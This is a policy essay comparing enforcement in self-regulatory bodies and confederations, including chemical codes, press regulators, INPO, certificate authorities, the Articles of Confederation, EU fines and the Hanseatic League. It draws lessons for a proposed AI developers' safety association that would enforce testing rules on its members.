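A body that never expels members may also attract companies with poor records. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarizes their findings. Companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

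That fits the idea that a polluter will not pay to join a program that is likely to expel it. But although the sample included 4,000 companies, the comparison between strict and lenient programs rests on only four programs. These came from different industries and served different purposes, so something other than expulsion could explain who joined. The study also provides more evidence about which companies join than about how they behave afterward.

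The history of one strict program suggests why some associations are willing to expel members. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes the code that the National Association of Chemical Distributors started in 1991. The association suspended several companies that missed the 1992 deadline for their first self-assessment, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three members that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside checker. After making on-site audits compulsory in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. It acknowledged the expulsions but would not name the companies.

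The distributors' association knew that its members accepted the audit for commercial reasons. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and the manufacturers' contracts gave them the right to inspect. A single audit that all manufacturers accepted spared a distributor with several suppliers from several different inspections. A distributor that failed to satisfy its suppliers could lose its supply of chemicals.

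Nash found that manufacturers were far more willing to police distributors than each other. In an earlier study, sixteen medium-sized chemical companies reacted to Responsible Care in very different ways, and some said it had changed little. Yet all sixteen had begun auditing their carriers, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short. A company risks little by disciplining a supplier it can replace. However, Nash had no data showing that the distributors' audits reduced spills or pollution, so their program is better evidence that a trade body can enforce its rules than that the rules worked.

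For SAFA, the nearest equivalent would be customers that bought only tested models. The American Chemistry Council had no such leverage over its members. Some reportedly resigned in the late 1990s when it pressed them to improve, and it said it had expelled none.

### Britain's newspapers

The Press Complaints Commission, which British newspapers set up and paid for, could do almost nothing to a member that defied it. From 1991 it judged complaints under a code that editors had written. It could make a newspaper print a critical ruling, but it could not fine anyone.

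The commission was also poorly equipped to investigate. In January 2007 a court jailed the royal editor of the *News of the World* and a private detective for intercepting voicemail messages. The commission looked into the affair but did not question the paper's former editor, Andy Coulson, because he had resigned and no longer worked in newspapers. When the *Guardian* reported in 2009 that interception was far more widespread, the commission found no new evidence that the *News of the World* had misled it. It withdrew that finding in July 2011, after it emerged that the paper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

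Britain's Press Complaints Commission lost control of a large publisher in January 2011, when the owner of the Express newspapers stopped paying its fees. The commission then stopped handling complaints about the owner's titles, so the owner avoided both the fees and the complaints process. A public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson concluded in 2012 that the commission had not really been a regulator, and the commission closed in 2014.

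Its successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the Express titles joined, tried to correct both weaknesses. Publishers sign contracts that bind them for a fixed term, which makes it harder to leave during a dispute. IPSO can open a standards investigation into serious and systemic failings and fine a publisher up to £1 million.

IPSO has used its power to decide where a ruling appears. In 2016, for example, it made the *Sun* announce on its front page that a headline claiming the Queen backed Brexit had broken the rules. But by its tenth anniversary in 2024, IPSO had never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, which is required before a fine.

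IPSO has not used its power to fine, and timidity seems a more likely reason than members fearing the fine too much to risk it, though either could explain the record. IPSO upholds complaints against its members every year, and the £1 million limit on fines is small for a national newspaper group. The newspapers also fund IPSO, and some important ones, including the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, never joined.

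To encourage publishers to join an officially approved regulator, Parliament passed a law in 2013 that would have made non-members pay both sides' legal costs in many libel and privacy cases, even when they won. Most newspapers opposed it as a threat to press freedom, and IPSO never sought approval. The government never brought that part of the law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. SAFA's founders should not count on a promised legal incentive until it takes effect.

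### The nuclear operators' institute

Supporters of self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as the scheme that succeeded. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Thomas notes that neither direct regulation nor insurance had prevented the accident. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined INPO.

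INPO sends a team to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers on loan from other operators, watches the staff at work and reads their records. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the report from the public but shares the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so one with a badly run plant has to face the others. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could close them all.

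INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this pressure did not get its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company a scathing letter in January 1988 that blamed its senior management. The company's chairman and president left within months, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

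Rees presents the episode as a demonstration of INPO's influence, and it is hard to imagine the Press Complaints Commission helping to remove a newspaper's owner. But the company put up with INPO's criticism while the plant was running, and changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed permission to reopen it. INPO seems to have been good at identifying who was responsible but much less able, on its own, to make them act.

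King and Lenox draw a similar lesson about INPO in general. They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." Insurance also gives INPO leverage over its members. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the NRC requires operators to carry insurance. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble keeping its plant open.

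Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants during the 1980s, and the industry has not had another accident like Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but researchers cannot tell how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and every operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is typical of concentrated industries, where almost everyone joins at once. Researchers would have the same difficulty with SAFA if all the leading developers joined in the same month.

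Like INPO, SAFA would have few members, all of which fear one another's accidents. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, with prices set by state regulators. An engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers from it. If an engineer from Alder inspected Birch, the two companies could be selling rival models to the same hospital a week later.

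### Web certificates

Companies that issue website certificates compete much as AI developers do, and several have lost most or all of this business for breaking the rules. Browsers use a certificate to confirm that a website belongs to, say, a particular bank. Each major browser maker keeps a list of issuers it trusts, and its browser warns users away from sites that rely on certificates from any other issuer.

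The CA/Browser Forum writes the common rules but does not punish anyone. Each browser maker decides for itself whether to remove a certificate issuer, and can do so in its next software update. It needs no permission from the issuer or a court, and the issuer cannot avoid removal by leaving the Forum. Acting separately also reduces the browser makers' antitrust risk.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, lost its business fastest. In the summer of 2011 hackers used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that let somebody spy on the email of Iranian users. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July but kept it from the browser makers. An Iranian user noticed a warning in late August, the browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

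Symantec was harder to remove because it was one of the largest issuers, and a sudden ban would have broken many honest websites. In 2017 Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Google announced a gradual withdrawal of trust, which it completed in Chrome in October 2018. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a minority stake in the company. Websites had time to replace their certificates, but Symantec also had time to find a buyer and recover much of its business's value.

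In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer. Google objected to years of violations less serious than a break-in, and to Entrust's broken promises to improve. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reached a similar decision a few weeks later. Certificates Entrust had already issued kept working until they expired, so its customers suffered less than Symantec's might have. Entrust sold its public certificate business in 2025.

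Detection has improved as well as punishment. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates unless their issuers record them in public logs, which anyone can search for mistakes. SAFA could likewise publish its members' dated test records before each release, without the dangerous details. Anyone could then have seen that Birch's record was missing on the day it released the model.

This system has a conflict of interest, because Google both makes the most popular browser and issues certificates. No study has compared the web with how it would have fared if browser makers had been more lenient. Still, the three cases show that private companies can end a competitor's business over a broken rule, and two of the cases involved firms much larger than DigiNotar.

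### AI developers' own pledges

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored them on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent.

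The Forum may not be responsible for its members' scores, because companies chose whether to join, a problem that also complicated the chemical studies. The members are large developers with safety teams and staff to write about their work, and they might have scored just as well without the Forum. The scores also measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose points. The study concludes that what the companies had done remained highly uncertain two years later, partly because the promises were vaguely worded and partly because nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance.

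A later promise, which twenty companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not done so about a year and a half later, including all three Chinese signatories. This is a poor record for a commitment that was easy to meet, since publishing a document didn't require access to a secret model.

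It is hard to hold companies to the frameworks that did appear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The researchers were more critical of the vague wording, which often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. SAFA's plan to clarify such commitments would therefore be useful even if SAFA never punished anyone.

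A developer can also rewrite its own promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, compares Anthropic's policy before and after it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic had committed to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, if its safety procedures could not keep up. It now promises to delay as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights. In its announcement, it explained that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention the one on deleting weights.

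Anthropic at least announced the main change. A SAFA member could not have made that change alone, because the other members would have had to agree to amend the rules or let the company leave. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 does not add that protection.

### Comparing the cases

| Scheme | How it detects a breach | Heaviest penalty, and its use | Cost of leaving | Outside backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
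| Responsible Care | Self-assessment; outside audits of management systems from 2005 | Expulsion; none in its first decade | Loss of the trade association's services | Little |
| Chemical distributors | Outside audits | Expulsion; at least 12 by 2000 | Possible loss of suppliers | Chemical manufacturers |
| Press Complaints Commission | Complaints | A published ruling; used often | Almost none | None |
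| IPSO | Complaints; power to investigate | £1 million fine; none in ten years | Limited, once a contract ends | None in force |
| INPO | Inspections by peers | Pressure on executives and a report to the NRC; both used | Trouble with insurance | NRC and insurers |
| Web certificates | Public logs and outside researchers | Removal from browsers; used repeatedly | Leaving the Forum does not avoid the penalty | Browser makers |
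| AI pledges | Outsiders reading what companies publish | Bad publicity | None | None |

Each reform in the table improved either detection or the penalty and left the other weak. Responsible Care gained outside auditors, but its members still had little reason to fear expulsion. IPSO gained the power to fine but still relied mainly on complaints from the public. Under the exit formula, improving one does little while the other stays close to zero. IPSO's record also suggests that SAFA might not use a penalty even if it had one.

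The nuclear operators and the certificate issuers had more to fear because leaving their industry body would not protect them from punishment. The NRC could close a plant even if its owner did not belong to INPO, and a browser maker could stop trusting an issuer's certificates even if the issuer did not belong to the Forum. Suppliers had a similar but weaker power over the distributors.

SAFA's founders have no regulator equivalent to the NRC, so the browser makers are probably the better model, with cloud companies taking their role. However, cloud companies would have more to lose by cutting off a developer. Google lost little revenue when Chrome stopped trusting Symantec. If it stopped supplying computing power to Anthropic, it would lose a very large customer and damage its investment in the company.

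## Why confederations and federations failed to enforce

Nuclear operators and certificate issuers could expect punishment from outside their industry body. Unions of states have rarely had outside help, so they have had to discipline their members themselves. They have been trying to do this for much longer than trade bodies have.

A confederation is a union whose center gives orders only to its member units and relies on them to comply. In a federation of states, the center also acts directly on individuals, for example by taxing them. A federation of associations has organizations as its members, so it can work much like a confederation. SAFA would work this way too, since it could order Birch to run a biological test, but Birch's managers would have to tell an engineer to do it.

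### Hamilton's argument

In December 1787 Alexander Hamilton was trying to win support in New York for the proposed US Constitution. It would replace the Articles of Confederation, under which Congress could ask the thirteen states for money and soldiers but could not tax anyone itself. In *The Federalist 15*, which he signed "Publius," Hamilton argued that a government of this kind could not work. His argument has four premises:

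1. A law needs a penalty for disobedience. Without one, it is only advice.
2. A government can impose a penalty in two ways, through the courts or by military force.
3. Courts can punish people, but they cannot make a state accept a judgment. Only an army can do that.
4. The leaders of each state will judge the center's orders by their own state's interests, so they will disobey some of them.

A center that commands only states must therefore either tolerate disobedience or go to war with a member.

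Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton explained why both choices were ruinous. If the center used force, the states that had broken the rules would side with one another against it, and a large state would win over some of its neighbors, so the first war would probably end the union. He noted that earlier confederacies had rarely tried force except against their weaker members. If the center did nothing, the obedient states would start breaking the rules too, and "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all." It would also be hard to tell whether a state that had not paid was unable or unwilling to pay.

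His remedy was to let the central government act on individuals through the courts. A state can defeat a request for money by doing nothing, or by passing a law that only appears to comply. Its leaders could stop a federal tax collector only by openly breaking the law, which is much riskier for them.

The second premise is the weakest, because Hamilton did not consider that a central authority can also withhold something its members want, such as money or trading rights.

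### What Congress asked for and what the states paid

Congress raised money through requisitions, which assigned each state a share of the common costs. The requisition of August 1786 asked for $3,777,062, including $645,843 from Virginia and $56,512 from Delaware. The payments were "obligatory on the States," according to its text in the digital archive Documenting the American South. But Congress had no court in which to sue a state that did not pay.

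The states paid roughly half of their quotas in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). In 1786 the Board of Treasury, which managed Congress's finances, sent the states a circular, reproduced by Documenting the American South. It said the board had asked for $11,977,062 since September 1782 and was still owed $8,523,252. The amount requested appears to include the August 1786 requisition, although the board counted payments only up to 30 June. Without that requisition, the states had paid about $3.45 million of $8.2 million, or 42 percent. Including it lowers the share to 29 percent. The states then paid only 2 percent of the August 1786 requisition, according to Financial History (2015).

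The shortage left Congress close to default. In the two and a half years to June 1786, it had only $39,032 in coin left for its debts after paying for the civil government. In March 1786 the Board of Treasury asked John Adams, the American minister in London, to avoid spending $80,000 that Congress had set aside for treaties with the Barbary powers of North Africa, because the board thought it might need the money for interest on Dutch loans.

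States used one another's failure to pay as an excuse. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, according to a textbook page, Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. Edmund Randolph of Virginia complained that every state had used "the probable delinquency of other States" as a pretext for not complying. Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (2000) quotes this remark and explains why the system gave states no reason to pay. If a dollar spent by Congress produced $4 in benefits shared equally among thirteen states, the state that paid it got back only 31 cents. Each state did better by letting the others pay, although all would have gained if everyone had paid.

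This theory predicts that usually one state or none would contribute, so it doesn't explain why the states paid as much as they did. In *Collective Action Under the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty compared their payments with the movements of Continental troops and with the federal debt held in each state, and found that states contributed when they gained locally, such as when the army was protecting their towns or their citizens would receive the interest. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examined requests for soldiers and found that, with one important caveat, self-interest explained the states' contributions better than duty to the union.

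*In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism* (Sobel, 1999) argues that the system of asking the states for money deserves a better reputation. Congress collected a larger share of what it requested from the states than the states collected of their own taxes, or the federal government of its taxes after 1789. *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (Dougherty, 2001) replied that the important question was whether the country got enough of the public goods that only a national government could supply. Dougherty seems right, since the new federal government took in about $3.7 million in 1792, more than the states had paid Congress in nearly four years.

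Congress lacked a national army to suppress Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts in 1786 and 1787. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) found that the states had enough resources to pay for one, but they did not provide it. Boston merchants helped pay for the state militia that put down the revolt.

Congress knew what was wrong but could not change it, because an amendment needed the approval of all thirteen states. In February 1781 it asked for the power to levy a 5 percent duty on imports, which it called "indispensably necessary" (quoted in *Coercive Powers Amendment*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2015). Rhode Island effectively killed the proposal, according to *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010). The proposal was finally defeated in December 1782 (*Grant of Temporary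 Power to Collect Import Duties*, Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024). Congress tried again in 1783, and this time New York was the last state to hold out.

James Madison, who served in Congress during the first attempt, had also helped draft an amendment in 1781 that would have let Congress use the army and navy against states that did not pay. Congress never sent the amendment to the states. Mittal and colleagues point out that by 1787 Madison had concluded that distrust among the states "may prevent the compliance of any," even if all were willing to comply. He gave up on voluntary payment and on coercing states, and helped design a government that could tax people directly.

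### Federal execution in Germany

The German Confederation, a union of 39 states founded in 1815, had the military power that Congress lacked. Its assembly, the Diet, could order a "federal execution" against a member government that broke federal law. Federal troops could then occupy the state and take over its government. The German governments set out this power in the *Final Act of the Viennese Ministerial Conferences*, which the Diet approved unanimously in 1820.

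The Diet used the power against the duchy of Brunswick in 1830 and the city of Frankfurt in 1834. In 1863 it acted against Holstein and Lauenburg, two small duchies ruled by the king of Denmark. None of the three cases required it to defeat a major German power.

In June 1866 Prussia sent troops into Holstein, which Austria was then administering. Austria asked the Diet to mobilize the federal army within fourteen days, a step toward federal execution against Prussia, and the motion passed by nine votes to six. The Spectator reported that week that Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and Württemberg had voted with Austria. Prussia's representative immediately declared the Confederation dissolved. According to an American diplomatic dispatch published by the Office of the Historian, Prussia also called the vote illegal.

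The federal army was no use because it consisted of the members' own troops. Prussia was supposed to supply three of the army's ten corps and had six more that it had no duty to supply. Prussia won the war in seven weeks. The Confederation's law barred members from leaving, but Prussia ended the Confederation and annexed Hanover, Electoral Hesse and Nassau, all of which had voted for the motion.

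The central authority used force mainly against weak members, and its attempt to discipline a strong one led to a civil war that ended the union. Hamilton had predicted most of this 79 years earlier.

### Fines in the European Union

The European Union has no army, yet most of its members have stayed. National courts apply much of its law directly to people and companies, as Hamilton would have wanted. The EU's limits on government borrowing bind only governments, so they are a fairer test of his argument.

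Governments that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3 percent of national income. Germany had insisted on strict rules in the 1990s, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended that the member states' finance ministers order both countries to cut their deficits, the last formal step before sanctions. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. Italy and Portugal, which had deficit problems of their own, sided with them, and the ministers suspended both cases in November.

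The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but held that the ministers did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations. The ministers loosened the rules in 2005.

After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU made it harder for ministers to protect one another. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine the Commission proposes takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes it down within ten days. The first real test came in 2016, after Spain and Portugal had missed their deficit targets. Spain's fine could have been about €2 billion, but the Commission proposed fines of zero for both countries, and the ministers agreed.

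The new voting rule could not help, because the leniency came from the Commission itself. The Commission had to consider public anger in two countries that had just been through years of austerity. It had also been lenient with France, and when an interviewer asked why, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, answered, "because it is France." In the euro's first quarter century, the EU never fined a country for running too large a deficit.

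The Court of Justice has been much stricter. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber that threatened the independence of Polish judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland sued over about €320 million of these deductions and lost in 2025. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary also refused, and the Commission again deducted the money.

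These cases undermine Hamilton's third premise. A court can penalize a state without using an army if the center already holds money the state wants. The deductions also shifted the advantage of doing nothing from Poland to the Commission. Poland could have avoided an ordinary fine by not paying it, but once the Commission had deducted the money, Poland had to go to court to get it back.

Collecting a penalty did not necessarily change a government's behavior. Hungary kept its asylum rules and let the debt grow, so its government apparently considered €365 million a year an acceptable price. Poland abolished the disciplinary chamber in 2022, but it also wanted the EU to release about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, so the daily penalty may have influenced the decision only a little.

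### The Teamsters and the Hanseatic towns

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, expelled its largest member, the Teamsters truck drivers' union, in December 1957. A Senate committee had uncovered widespread corruption in the union, and its members had responded by electing Jimmy Hoffa, one of the committee's main targets, as president. Delegates at the AFL-CIO's convention voted for expulsion by more than four to one.

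Expulsion from the AFL-CIO did the Teamsters little harm because their right to bargain with employers came from federal labor law, not from the federation. The union had roughly 1.4 million members when the AFL-CIO expelled it and around 2 million by the mid-1970s. In 1964 Hoffa negotiated the first national contract for freight drivers. Expulsion also freed the union from the federation's agreement against poaching other unions' members. The AFL-CIO lost the dues of about a tenth of its membership, and in 1987 it took the Teamsters back.

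Expulsion can work better when the expelled organization's members have another one to join. The AFL-CIO also expelled the bakery workers' union in 1957, but it set up a rival union, which attracted a large share of the bakers. It created no rival for the truck drivers.

The courts did more than the AFL-CIO to change the Teamsters. Hoffa went to prison in 1967 for jury tampering and fraud. In 1988 the Justice Department sued the union under a law against organized crime, and the following year the union accepted a settlement that let court-appointed officials investigate corruption and supervise its elections. Over the next decades, those officials forced hundreds of people out of the union. This is close to Hamilton's remedy, because the government stopped relying on the union's leaders and used the courts against individuals.

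The Hanseatic League had much more success with expulsion. This loose union of mostly German trading towns was strongest from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century. It had no standing army or regular income, and each town's council decided whether to carry out the League's decisions. In 1469, after England seized German merchants' goods over an attack on English ships, the League denied being a corporation, replying that it had no common seal or treasury and could not be held responsible for what individual towns did.

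The League did have trading privileges in foreign ports, including London and Bruges. Merchants from an excluded town could no longer use them, and the other towns were supposed to stop trading with it. The League excluded Brunswick in 1375, after rebels there overthrew the town council and killed some of its members. Brunswick gave in after five years, and its envoys had to walk barefoot through Lübeck to ask for forgiveness.

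Cologne stayed out of the Hanseatic League for as long as it could get trading privileges without it. The League excluded the city in 1471 for siding with England in a trade war, but the English king let Cologne's merchants keep their rights in London. When England made peace with the League in 1474, it agreed to withdraw those rights, and Cologne had rejoined by 1476.

The threat of exclusion weakened as the privileges disappeared. Elizabeth I closed the League's base in London in 1598, and towns saw less reason to obey or even attend meetings. The last general assembly met in 1669.

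### Which faults would SAFA share?

The fault of letting fellow offenders vote on penalties carries over almost unchanged if SAFA's members decide cases. Three founders that each expect to miss a deadline at some point have the same reason to excuse one another as the finance ministers did in 2003. Independent judges would help, but the zero fines of 2016 suggest that independence from the members is not enough. The Commission needed the governments' cooperation on many other matters, while the Court's judges had only a case to decide. Like the Commission, SAFA's staff would need cooperation from a member they judge, because they would depend on Birch for access to its next model. The decision should therefore go to people who need nothing from Birch, such as outside arbitrators.

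Hamilton's point about weak members would also apply to SAFA. Its founders would all be strong, but if smaller developers joined later, SAFA might find it easier to punish them first. Doing so would confirm Cohere's suspicion that the large companies had designed the body for their own benefit.

**Income that members can withhold.** The comparison with Congress is weaker here, because SAFA could sue a founder for unpaid dues. Its members would also be more likely to pay because there are few of them. If a dollar spent on shared testing brought the developers $4 in total benefits, each of three equal members would get back $1.33, so each would have a reason to pay even if the others did not. With thirteen members, each would get back only about $0.31 and would lose money by paying alone.

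However, developers would count only their own share of the benefits. Dougherty's finding about local gains suggests that they would pay more willingly for warnings about attacks on their own systems than for tests that mainly protect the public. The EU can also deduct penalties from the large sums it pays its members. SAFA would pay its members nothing, so it would need a bond from which to deduct them.

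Hamilton worried that a state could always claim it could not pay. Birch could similarly claim that the equipment for a biological test was not available in time. But a rule against releasing an untested model leaves little room for this excuse, since any developer can wait.

**Unanimity for change.** SAFA can avoid a unanimity rule if its founders agree at the start to accept amendments passed by a majority. Such a rule would also do less damage in a small group. If each member had a 90 percent chance of approving a change, independently of the others, all thirteen states would approve it about 25 percent of the time and all three founders about 73 percent of the time. Delay, however, would harm SAFA more. The first proposal for an import duty took 22 months to fail, and in that time developers could release several generations of models that an outdated test did not cover.

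**Expulsion as the only serious penalty.** SAFA would share this fault if its founders agreed only to follow the rules or leave. An expelled developer could then do as well as the Teamsters did, because customers would still want its models, just as employers still had to bargain with the truck drivers. The Hanseatic League made exclusion painful by having the other towns stop trading with the offender. Today that would be a group boycott, which antitrust law might forbid. SAFA can more safely copy the EU's deductions by using bonds and fixed fines, which let it punish a member without expelling it.

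### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Hamilton's third premise is false for companies. American courts order companies to pay debts every day, and companies nearly always pay, because a court can otherwise seize their assets. An injunction also binds a company's officers and employees once they know about it, so a Birch executive who released a model in defiance of a court order could be personally in contempt. Licensing safety officers would also let SAFA act against individuals without waiting for a judge.

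Unlike Prussia, a developer could not defeat SAFA's other members in war and take them over, though it could spend heavily on lawyers. SAFA could not lawfully use force either, but it would not need to if a court would enforce its agreement. Its members would therefore mostly be choosing between suing a large offender and tolerating it, rather than between war and toleration, which should make them more willing to confront the offender than the German states were.

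SAFA would still be tempted to tolerate breaches, and they could spread faster among companies than among states. Connecticut lost no customers to New Jersey when both refused to pay Congress. But if Birch released an untested model and SAFA did nothing, Alder could lose sales within days and would have an immediate reason to skip its own test. Because SAFA has only three members, a single imitator would put most of them in breach.

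Companies can also leave more easily than states. Prussia had to fight a war to leave the German Confederation, while Birch would only have to give notice and wait out the notice period.
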